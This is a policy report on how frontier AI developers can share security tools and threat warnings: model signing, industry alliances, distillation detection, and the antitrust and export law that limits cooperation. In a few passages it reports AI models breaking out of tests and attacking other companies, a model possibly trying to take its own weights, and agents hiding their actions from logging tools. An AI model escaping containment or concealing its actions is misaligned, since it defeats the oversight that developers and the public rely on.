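If an attacker changes one byte in one file, one of the 200 hashes won't match and the check will fail. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature will no longer match. The check also catches missing files. Because every file has its own hash, the user can tell which one is wrong and download 5 GB again instead of the whole terabyte. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the model takes a little over eight minutes, which may tempt a company that often restarts its models to skip the check.

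The user also needs to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The user specifies which account should have signed the model. If someone else signs a model in the developer's name, Sigstore's public log will record it, and the developer can detect it by monitoring the log. But a frontier developer may not want a public record each time it signs an unreleased model, since the dates could reveal something about its training schedule. It can instead run a private log or use ordinary keys, including keys kept in hardware devices.

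*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking its signature whenever someone uploads, deploys or reuses it. This leaves fewer points at which a change could go unnoticed.

A valid signature shows that the files came from whoever controls a particular key or account and haven't changed since they were signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe. If an intruder plants a backdoor during training, the developer will hash and sign the altered files, and every later check will pass. Google points out that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training systems. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could trick a user into loading it. The check covers only files on disk, so it can't detect later tampering with the weights in memory. Detecting that tampering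 requires a method such as recomputing the model's answers, which Anthropic and others have studied.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by a particular party. The user decides whether to trust that party and then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting the signer.

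The checking software can fail too. Sigstore's *Releases* page records that version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made some failed checks look as if they had passed. Because a false pass is more reassuring than no result, a user who never updated from the first version could have been worse off than one with no checker.

Signing tools also need maintenance because cryptography changes. Sigstore's designers deliberately used a single signature method, based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, almost everywhere. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (Trail of Bits, January 2026) explained how the security firm had made that method replaceable in Sigstore's main components and written code for two post-quantum methods. The work looked well timed by December, when the NSA's guidance led Valsorda to doubt such curves. If he is right, publishers may have to sign their models again with a newer method.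 Those who keep their keys in hardware devices would first need an update to the model-signing software, because version 1.1.1 accepts only elliptic-curve keys from such devices.

NVIDIA already signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was building a prototype. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview, a feature customers can try before Red Hat fully supports it. A signature protects only the people who check it, so a count of successful and failed checks would be much better evidence of the method's value than its adoption by publishers and suppliers.

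### Where shared work can live

For a developer looking for a neutral host, candidates include OpenSSF, CoSAI, and the newest of the three, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026.

| Host | Frontier developers | Governance | Main output | Best evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI are members; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not joined by early August | Linux Foundation, since September 2026 | Tools for securing AI agents, and draft incident guidelines | Uber runs one of the tools on 30,000 devices |
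| CoSAI | Founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Technical committee with co-chairs from IBM and Anthropic, under the standards body OASIS | Guidance papers | Hard to measure, because readers need not report what they adopt |
| OpenSSF's AI working group | Google staff help lead it | Technical council, within the Linux Foundation | The model-signing format and software | NVIDIA signs the models it hosts |

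The Alliance grew from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120 organisations in eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Joining evidently takes little effort, so code and staff time are better signs of commitment than the number of members. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, had already pointed out who was missing at the launch. Of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, only Amazon and Microsoft had joined the Alliance.

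CoSAI includes the developers that the Alliance lacks, and it has separate groups working on subjects such as the AI supply chain and preparing defenders. However, it mostly publishes advice, which each company still has to turn into software. It would suit a developer that wants rivals to agree on a method, while OpenSSF would suit one that already has code to hand over.

Standards groups could easily duplicate one another's work. Several of them, including CoSAI, have agreed to coordinate under the name MOSAIC because they think AI security standards are too fragmented. They chose light coordination over new committees, and each group remains independent, so they don't have to merge standards that overlap.

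### The Alliance's incident guidelines

The Alliance's main attempt at a common method is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a first draft. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the draft with other members soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other companies. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses from members, much as NASA collects safety reports from aviation. It would then look for recurring causes and publish remedies.

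According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company that discovered one of its AI agents had exposed a customer's files would have 72 hours to warn the customer and four business days to tell the exchange. Within 30 days it would publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits.

Investigators would then try to identify which control had failed. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, they would check whether a cloud, testing or software partner had undermined a protection the company relied on. They would need to preserve prompts, logs, software versions, credentials and a full timeline. If several companies had accidentally left test machines connected to the internet, the exchange might recommend blocking all outgoing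 connections except those on an approved list. It could also publish a ready-made configuration that does this, which would be much easier for a small security team to use than a report.

The draft treats reporting as a way to learn and leaves out enforcement. That may encourage companies to be frank, but it brings back the problem in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, in which companies free to choose how much to share end up sharing nothing. Confidentiality and useful lessons from other members may be enough to get companies to report small incidents, but are less likely to be enough for embarrassing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents are among those others could learn most from, are also outside the Alliance.

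### The case for openness and the doubts about NVIDIA

NVIDIA argues that defenders need AI tools they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation. NVIDIA also thinks relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* adds that portable defences keep working when a company changes its models or suppliers.

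The argument for open security tools is strong because a company can't be sure that a closed tool will be available in an emergency, and it can't fix the tool itself. The Alliance also wants to protect open model weights, but the case for that is harder to make. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the claim that open weights necessarily give defenders an advantage. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* reports that Anthropic stayed out of the Alliance because of his concern about the abuse of open weights.

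Google and OpenAI had not joined the Alliance by early August. Both signed an open letter in support of open weights, organised by NVIDIA's chief executive, so disagreement over open weights can't easily explain their absence. They may not want a rival or supplier to run the Alliance, or they may prefer the groups they already belong to. They aren't opposed to shared security work in general, since both, along with Anthropic and several other companies, contributed to the $12.5 million in grants for open-source security that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March 2026.

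NVIDIA benefits commercially when more companies run their own models, because it sells more chips, and when no single AI developer is powerful enough to dictate terms to its suppliers. The columnist Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" for a single company to direct most of a consortium's work. He welcomed the move to the Linux Foundation on 2 September and expected it to make other companies more willing to contribute. The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members at that point.

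A neutral host solves only part of the problem, because other members are already building on NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes OpenShell, the company's program for limiting what an AI agent can see and do. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of OpenShell, and Okta is building examples of secure logins for agents inside it. CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's models. If much of the shared software ends up needing OpenShell, NVIDIA could keep considerable control by employing its maintainers. It would be evidence of the Alliance's independence if DefenseClaw also ran on a competitor's software, or if people outside NVIDIA could approve changes to OpenShell.

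The list of contributions also makes the Alliance look more productive than it has been. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a format for storing weights, to a different foundation. HPE contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, an existing identity project. Collecting such projects in one place is useful, but most of the work would probably have happened without the Alliance.

### Tools for AI users and tools for frontier developers

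Most of what the Alliance offers is for businesses that use AI agents. These businesses want to stop agents from reading the wrong files or sending customer data to strangers. A frontier developer has the same worry about its own agents, but it also has to protect its model weights from spies, insiders and possibly the model itself.

| Kind of tool | Use to an ordinary business | Use inside a frontier developer |
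|---|---|---|
| Model tests and filters, such as NVIDIA's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT | Finds prompts that cause harmful answers or leaks | Helps to prevent misuse, but does almost nothing against weight theft |
| Agent limits and records, such as OpenShell and Uber's ADR | Controls and logs what office agents do | Useful for research agents, after tests against models capable of looking for a way out |
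| Flaw finders, such as Capital One's VulnHunter | Finds bugs in company software | Just as useful, including for code near the weights |
| Machine identity, such as SPIFFE/SPIRE | Lets programs prove who they are before they exchange data | Useful between the systems that handle weights |
| Safe model files, such as Safetensors | Prevents a downloaded model file from running hidden code | Useful whenever weights move between systems |
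| Model signing | Detects altered downloads | Detects changes between training, storage and use |

The best figures on use come from Uber, whose ADR tool reconstructs what an agent did and why. The tool handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. This is good evidence that the design works in a large business, but it doesn't show that other companies have managed to install the parts Uber released, or that the tool would catch a frontier model trying to hide its actions.

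NVIDIA's August list includes no tools that cap outbound data in hardware, check attestation reports from different chips or keep weights in a tamper-resistant device. Far fewer companies need these tools, and outsiders can't test them properly without expensive equipment, so an alliance of 120 mostly ordinary businesses is unlikely to prioritize them. The developers that need them will probably have to start those projects themselves.

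Even a useful tool may be unsuitable for the machines that hold the weights, where RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for as little outside code as possible. The model-signing package lists eight dependencies, some of which will have dependencies of their own, and a cautious developer would have to review them all. The developer might do better to write its own small checker for the public format. It could also run the standard package on a separate machine and admit only files that pass to the protected network. Open standards can be useful to a frontier developer even when it can't use the accompanying open software.

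### A hub that shows what has been reviewed

Anyone choosing among these tools has to work out which are trustworthy, still maintained and suited to the job. Gekker and colleagues propose a resource hub for tools, guidance and educational materials, which would help with this. A plain list of links would be easy to make but would soon mislead people, because a tool that was worth listing last year may no longer be maintained.

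The hub could avoid this by giving each tool one of four labels.

| Label | What it would mean | When the hub would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The tool has a licence, a threat model and a named maintainer, but nobody has tested it for the hub | After a review |
| Reviewed | An independent reviewer has tested one particular version against its threat model | After a major new release, or after a year |
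| Review expired | The tool may be fine, but the review no longer applies | After a new review |
| Outdated | The maintainers have stopped work, or a serious flaw has gone unfixed for 90 days | After a fix and a new review |

Each review should cover a single version and include its hash, so that users can check they have the same files the reviewer tested. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a popular tool to pass, take over a maintainer's account and release a malicious update that seemed to have the hub's approval. Each entry should also name the reviewer's employer, because many of the people qualified to judge these tools work for companies that sell them.

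The entry for model signing might explain that version 1.1.1 detects changes made to a model after signing but not backdoors planted before then. It would include the maintainers' "alpha" label. It could recommend the package to businesses that download models and advise frontier developers to keep it off the machines that hold their model weights.

Reviews would be the main expense. If the hub covered 150 tools and spent two days a year on each, it would need 300 working days a year, the work of one to two full-time reviewers. Two days is enough to install a program, read its threat model and try some obvious attacks, but not to judge whether it would withstand an attack by a state. Testing ten tools to that standard, at 30 days each, would take another 300 days. Reviewers should therefore state how long they spent and which RAND Security Level they had in mind, since a tool that is good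 enough for SL2 could be dangerous to rely on at SL4.

Incident reports could help the hub decide what to review first. If several companies told SAFE that the same tool had failed, the hub could immediately mark the tool's review as expired, without revealing who reported the failures.

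## Sharing among competing companies within competition and export law

A company that publishes a security tool on its own has made no agreement with a rival, and US export rules mostly don't apply to published information. Private sharing is legally harder. When a developer gives a warning or a program only to chosen competitors, its lawyers have to consider both competition law and export law, and the warning may be out of date before they finish.

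### How the Frontier Model Forum's channel works

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel that outsiders know about. Its six members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model capabilities. Their March 2025 agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's public account of it includes no requirement to report any particular finding.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, all solely for safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and repairing the recipient's own systems. If one member reports a prompt that gets past its filters, another may use it to improve its own filters but not to win over the first member's customers.

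The channel leaves out SpaceXAI, every startup and every company based outside the United States, so its warnings may never reach the least secure developers. The Forum wants to admit other frontier companies and is considering sharing with governments. It has reason to expand slowly, since each new member increases the risk that a warning will leak.

Outsiders can't tell how well the channel works. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but doesn't describe any. It gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived or how often recipients acted on them. It also doesn't show whether all six members contribute or some only receive warnings, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model would predict. The Forum could publish yearly counts without helping attackers.

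### Cooperation against adversarial distillation

The best-known use of the channel is to share information about adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model against that company's terms. The imitator opens many accounts, asks questions chosen to bring out a particular skill, such as writing code, and trains on the answers. Each question may look ordinary, so the developer of the copied model has to look for patterns across accounts.

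In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect these campaigns, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A likely reason is that sharing spares each developer from repeating another's investigation. Suppose a campaign runs 300 accounts at each of three developers, spread evenly over the same 60 network addresses. If one developer identifies 20 of the addresses and shares them, each of the others can find 100 suspicious accounts the same day.

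In August, however, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argued that fear of antitrust law, the American name for competition law, was keeping US companies from working together to stop distillation. It quotes the Forum's executive director, who told Congress in June that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

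The two accounts are compatible if the April cooperation covered only detection. A company that receives a list of addresses still decides for itself which accounts to close. To counter distillation together, the companies might agree to close the same accounts, or to offer a new model only to trusted customers for its first few months. Competition law treats such joint decisions about whom to serve and what to sell much more strictly than sharing information for detection.

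Better detection could still achieve a lot. Just Security cites a list, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, of information that would be useful to share: account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hashed prompt is a fingerprint that lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so hashes will catch only careless imitators. Patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise, but describing them may reveal more about how a company monitors its customers.

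It is less clear how much the United States would gain. The Forum's director testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Those figures don't separate the effect of distillation from that of the foreign companies' own research, so they can't show how much of the lead better cooperation would restore.

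### The proposed AI information sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Banks and electricity companies have used similar centres since the late 1990s to warn one another about attacks.

| | Forum's channel | Proposed AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A non-profit that its members support | The Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director |
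| Who takes part | Six developers | Companies across the critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and health care |
| Scope | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Threats to the security of AI generally |
| Handling rules | Nine permitted uses | None in the plan |
| Access tiers | One, for members | None in the plan |

The centre could borrow its handling rules from the Traffic Light Protocol, which existing centres commonly use. A sender marks each warning with a colour. Red restricts it to the individuals who receive it, amber to their organisations and the clients who need it, and green to the wider community. Clear means anyone may pass it on.

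These colours would fit three tiers of access. If an intruder used a new method to copy weights, the centre could send the full technical account to frontier developers and their cloud suppliers. Other companies that run AI systems could receive the intruder's addresses and the name of the affected software. A hospital might receive only an instruction to install an update. Without tiers, the centre would have to choose between sending thousands of organisations details they don't need and sending developers too little.

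Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because the existing ones can build on established trust. He runs one of those channels, but his advice makes sense for the most sensitive material. Developers may also tell a government-run centre less than they tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if sharing information can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Developers should probably keep exchanging details through the Forum, and the AI-ISAC should pass on the parts that other industries can use.

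### Warnings and software need different agreements

A threat warning loses value quickly because intruders change their addresses and tools. Suppose it loses half its value every three days. If lawyers take two weeks to approve it, about 4% of the value is left. If they have already approved that type of information and an analyst sends it the next day, 79% is left. Companies should therefore settle the legal questions for each type of warning in advance, so that security staff can send one without asking again.

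For a program that will run for five years, a two-week delay matters much less than whether somebody will fix it when the chips or the operating system change. Designs also need upkeep, since a supplier may stop making a part or an attacker may find a way round the design. An agreement to share software or designs should specify who maintains them, who pays and what happens if a company leaves. A warning needs no such terms, but it should have an expiry date so that recipients don't keep blocking an address that now belongs to someone innocent.

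### Where US antitrust law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains the two standards that courts apply to such agreements. A case involving AI security would go roughly as follows:

1. The court asks whether separate companies made an agreement. It doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what the companies said and did. A developer that publishes its rate limiter and hopes others will copy it has acted alone.
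2. The court asks whether the agreement is a plain restriction on competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output. These are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without weighing their effects.
3. It judges most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
4. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies can point to benefits for competition, such as a better or cheaper product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

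When three companies share a defensive tool, each spends less on security and still sets its own prices, output and model release dates. A plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition, so the case would probably fail at the third step.

| What the companies agree to do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Exchange signs of an intruder | Low, if each decides how to respond |
| Build a theft detector that each may use or ignore | Low, under the rule of reason |
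| Close the same suspected customer's accounts | Higher, because it resembles a group boycott |
| Hold back new models until everyone has installed the detector | High, because it limits output |
| Add the same security charge to their prices | Very high, because it is price fixing |

A good motive does little to help with the last two. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defense that competition itself is dangerous. Security can be a good reason for companies to build a tool together, but they can't rely on it to justify restricting competition.

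In a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026, four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a slowdown in an essay and said that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements like these and cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

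The suit concerns the pace of AI development, and its allegations would not apply to a shared rate limiter. But the plaintiffs demand treble damages (three times their loss), and private plaintiffs can bring such cases whether or not government enforcers agree with them. A company's lawyers may reasonably worry about spending several years defending against even a weak case.

### Protection for joint research

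The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies lose an antitrust suit over the research, they pay only actual damages instead of triple. To get that limit, they have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a notice naming the companies and describing the project's aims.

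This suits a joint software project, which needs a written agreement anyway. It is too slow and formal for a researcher who has just found a flaw and wants to phone a colleague at another company. It also does not protect agreements that limit output. Attackers may learn from the public notice that a defence is coming, but a sentence about "tools to detect unauthorised transfers of data" would reveal little.

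Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy. The withdrawal made lawyers more nervous, but frontier developers probably lost little protection. The general safety zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, which several leading developers would easily exceed together. A separate zone for joint research applied only if there were at least three independent rival efforts.

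In February 2026, the agencies asked the public for advice on a replacement. RAND and several policy groups urged them to cover AI security. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for joint decisions to slow new releases, but several wanted official guidance, so the inquiry evidently hadn't settled the matter by then.

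Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The review often takes months, which is workable for a company that plans to spend two years building a tool but too slow for one with an urgent warning to share.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law covers

Warnings have stronger protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Under the act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an intruder's addresses or a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", which include techniques and devices that detect or block an attack. The sender must remove personal information it knows is unrelated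 to the threat. The law doesn't protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

| Output | Likely cover under CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| Warning about an intruder | Strong |
| Details of a software flaw | Strong |
| Rate limiter or theft detector | Good, if the companies share it to stop known or suspected threats |
| Standard or network design | Uncertain, because much of it concerns general practice |
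| Jailbreak that produces dangerous answers | Uncertain, because nobody has necessarily broken into a computer |
| Finding that a model can help to make a weapon | Weak |
| Signs of distillation | Depends on how the imitator got access |

Distillation is a difficult case because the law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. If an imitator uses stolen passwords, a warning about it should qualify. If it opens and pays for its own accounts and breaks only the rule against training on the answers, the companies have a weaker claim that their warning qualifies. Many of these accounts are commercial, though, so lawyers can argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

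The law may not last. It first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. One extension ran only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. The dispute was unresolved in November, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

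If CISA 2015 lapses, it still covers exchanges that companies made while it was in force. Most new warnings would remain lawful under the rule of reason, but companies could no longer rely on an explicit exemption. They should therefore write a sharing agreement that would be acceptable without CISA 2015, so that security staff can keep sending warnings whenever Congress misses a deadline to renew the law.

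### The bill on AI security risks

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would fill some of the gaps. A senator and a representative from each party introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the same day (FastDemocracy, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

According to Just Security, the bill would cover six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies could share information about these risks and help one another reduce them. They could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first.

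This protection would be weaker than CISA 2015's. The bill offers an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. That could be hard in a distillation case, because a developer also loses money when an imitator sells a cheaper copy of its model. A plaintiff could argue that the developer wanted to protect its profits, and it might have to hand over years of internal messages to prove otherwise. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a main purpose instead of an exclusive one, but that would also make the defence easier to abuse.

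The case for the bill depends on how much antitrust law deters companies from working together. In its summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) argues that legal uncertainty discourages joint work on threats, testing and safeguards. The Forum director's testimony supports this, and employees of some developers have said the same off the record. Felstead adds that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators.

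There are reasons to doubt that the law is the main obstacle. The Just Security article is by people who had developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals may also use the law as an excuse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. By September, OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without an exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

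Current law probably permits nearly all sharing of warnings and defensive tools, and the uncertainty mainly slows companies down. A clear statement from the agencies would remove most of the delay. They issued one for cyber threats in 2014, after finding that lawyers had advised companies not to share. Private plaintiffs could still sue, so Congress passed CISA 2015. For tools and warnings, a short amendment to that law would be simpler than the new bill. Joint delays are harder to protect, because no guidance can make a serious restriction on output safe from lawsuits.

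### What enforcers fear

Competition authorities worry that large companies will use safety to keep out smaller ones. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate.

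Others in the administration have sounded more open or more hostile. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official thinks enforcers need to hear more about joint safety work before judging it. Later, the administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

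Most of this criticism is about slowing AI development, but shared security work can also harm competition. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down a standard that would have allowed plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a company behind the scheme could be liable. AI developers could do something similar by writing an attestation standard that only one chip maker's products can meet, or by requiring buildings that no startup can afford.

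A joint project can guard against this by admitting any developer that meets published security conditions, and by writing standards that specify what a system must achieve rather than whose product it uses. The group can still reasonably exclude a company with weak security, which might leak the group's warnings, but it should be able to say which condition the company failed and how the company could qualify.

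### Export rules

Restricted sharing among trusted companies can also break export law, even if nothing physically leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled source code or technical information to a foreign citizen in California can count as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States. Sending the same code to a partner's engineers in London is an ordinary export.

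The regulations generally exempt published information, meaning information available to the public without limits on passing it on. A developer that puts its rate limiter on a public website can usually let people anywhere download it. If it sends the code to two rivals under a confidentiality agreement, the exemption doesn't apply, because the agreement limits who else may see it. The developer then has to find out whether the code is controlled and, if so, where the developer may send it. This is a good reason to release a tool openly if it is safe to publish.

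Encryption software has additional rules. Public source code can qualify for the exemption for published encryption software, but the company must notify the Commerce Department and the NSA if the code uses non-standard cryptography. A finished program can qualify only if its source code is public too. The simplest course for something like an attestation checker is to use standard cryptography and publish the source.

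Companies can often share private encryption code more easily than they might expect. A licence exception lets US companies give it to most of their foreign employees for internal work, though not to citizens of a few embargoed countries. Companies need to check separately whether they can share it with foreign partners. The controls on technology for hacking tools also exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Designs for advanced chips face stricter limits, so a joint project on a tamper-resistant module for model weights might need licences for some of its engineers.

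Meserole asked for clearer guidance on export controls as well as antitrust, which suggests that frontier developers still find the legal limits hard to judge. The rules can also change suddenly. In 2026, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. A joint agreement should name someone at each company who can stop transfers the same day if the rules change.

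### Three companies build a theft detector

Three US developers, A, B and C, decide to build a program that monitors data leaving the machines that store their model weights. It should recognise pieces of a model even when a thief has compressed or disguised them. Each company will run its own copy.

The companies begin with a written agreement that describes the tool, divides the cost and names the maintainers. It also states that each company may use another detector, build a competing one or leave the project. Their lawyers notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing it. Before anyone shares code, an export specialist checks which parts are controlled, which countries the engineers come from and where they work.

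| Subject | The companies can exchange | Each company keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ways that thieves disguise weights | Its own unrepaired weaknesses, unless the others are also exposed |
| Traffic | Artificial data made for testing | Real traffic, which shows how much customers use its models |
| Models | File formats that the tool must recognise | The size, structure and release date of unreleased models |
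| Results | Missed thefts and false alarms on the shared tests | Its own alarm settings |
| Money | The cost of the joint work | Prices, total security budget and chip orders |

Even an average can reveal too much in a group of three. If A sends out 30 terabytes a day and learns that the three companies average 60, it knows that B and C send 150 between them. An older rule for surveys of prices and costs, which the agencies have also withdrawn, required data at least three months old from at least five companies. Three companies can't meet the five-company minimum, so artificial data is safer. They can also hire an outside tester to run the detector on each company's real traffic and report only the faults in the program.

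The companies should record each meeting's attendees and agenda, which files they exchanged and who approved each transfer. Each company should also write down its own reasons for installing or rejecting the detector. These records could help show that the companies cooperated on a tool but made their business decisions separately. They could also become evidence against the companies, so engineers should take legal questions to their company's lawyers instead of debating them in a shared chat.

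The hardest moment may come when the detector catches an intruder, say at C. C can immediately send A and B the intruder's addresses and a description of the method, because the companies approved that kind of warning in advance. If A then suggests that all three postpone their next models until they have checked their systems, the engineers should end that discussion, record that they did so and tell their lawyers. Each company can still delay its own model, but it has to decide alone unless Congress changes the law.

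## Deciding who gets restricted access

Suppose the theft detector built by companies A, B and C works well, and other organisations ask for a copy. The three companies can publish most of the code but not its rules for recognising disguised weights, because a thief who had the rules could keep testing disguises against them until one got through. The companies therefore have to decide who else may have the rules and on what terms.

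They could ask five questions about each applicant:

- Does it protect something that thieves want, and would it put the rules to use soon?
- Can it keep the rules safe, given how many people and machines would have access to them?
- Could the companies find out if it broke the terms, and do anything about it?
- If the rules leaked from this applicant, who would probably get them, and what could they do with them?
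- Would it contribute something back, such as reports of thefts that the detector missed?

Adding up scores would be a mistake, because a great need for the rules doesn't make up for a badly protected network. An applicant that can't keep the rules safe may still deserve help in another form. Contribution should count least, because the least secure developers may have little to offer, yet protecting them may do the public the most good.

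### Eight kinds of applicant

| Applicant | Why it might need the rules | Main worry | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier developers | The same thieves want their weights | They may spend the savings on competing | Full rules, if they meet published security conditions |
| Cloud and chip firms | They hold developers' weights or build the machines that do | One breach could affect several developers | Full rules for the teams that run those machines |
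| Security agencies | They track the most capable thieves | They also steal secrets from other countries | Full rules for defensive units only |
| Open-source maintainers | The detector may depend on their code | Many are volunteers without secure offices | Reports of flaws in their own code, with suggested fixes |
| Evaluators and academics | They may find disguises that the rules miss | Their systems may be less secure | Supervised access on the owners' machines |
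| Small developers | They may have valuable models and few security staff | They may be unable to protect the rules | Alerts from a detector that someone else runs |
| Allied governments' AI institutes | They assess developers' safeguards | Material may spread from one institute to many | Test results, and full rules for one or two institutes |
| Chinese developers | Thieves may want their models too | Chinese state hackers could learn to avoid detection | Public standards and urgent warnings |

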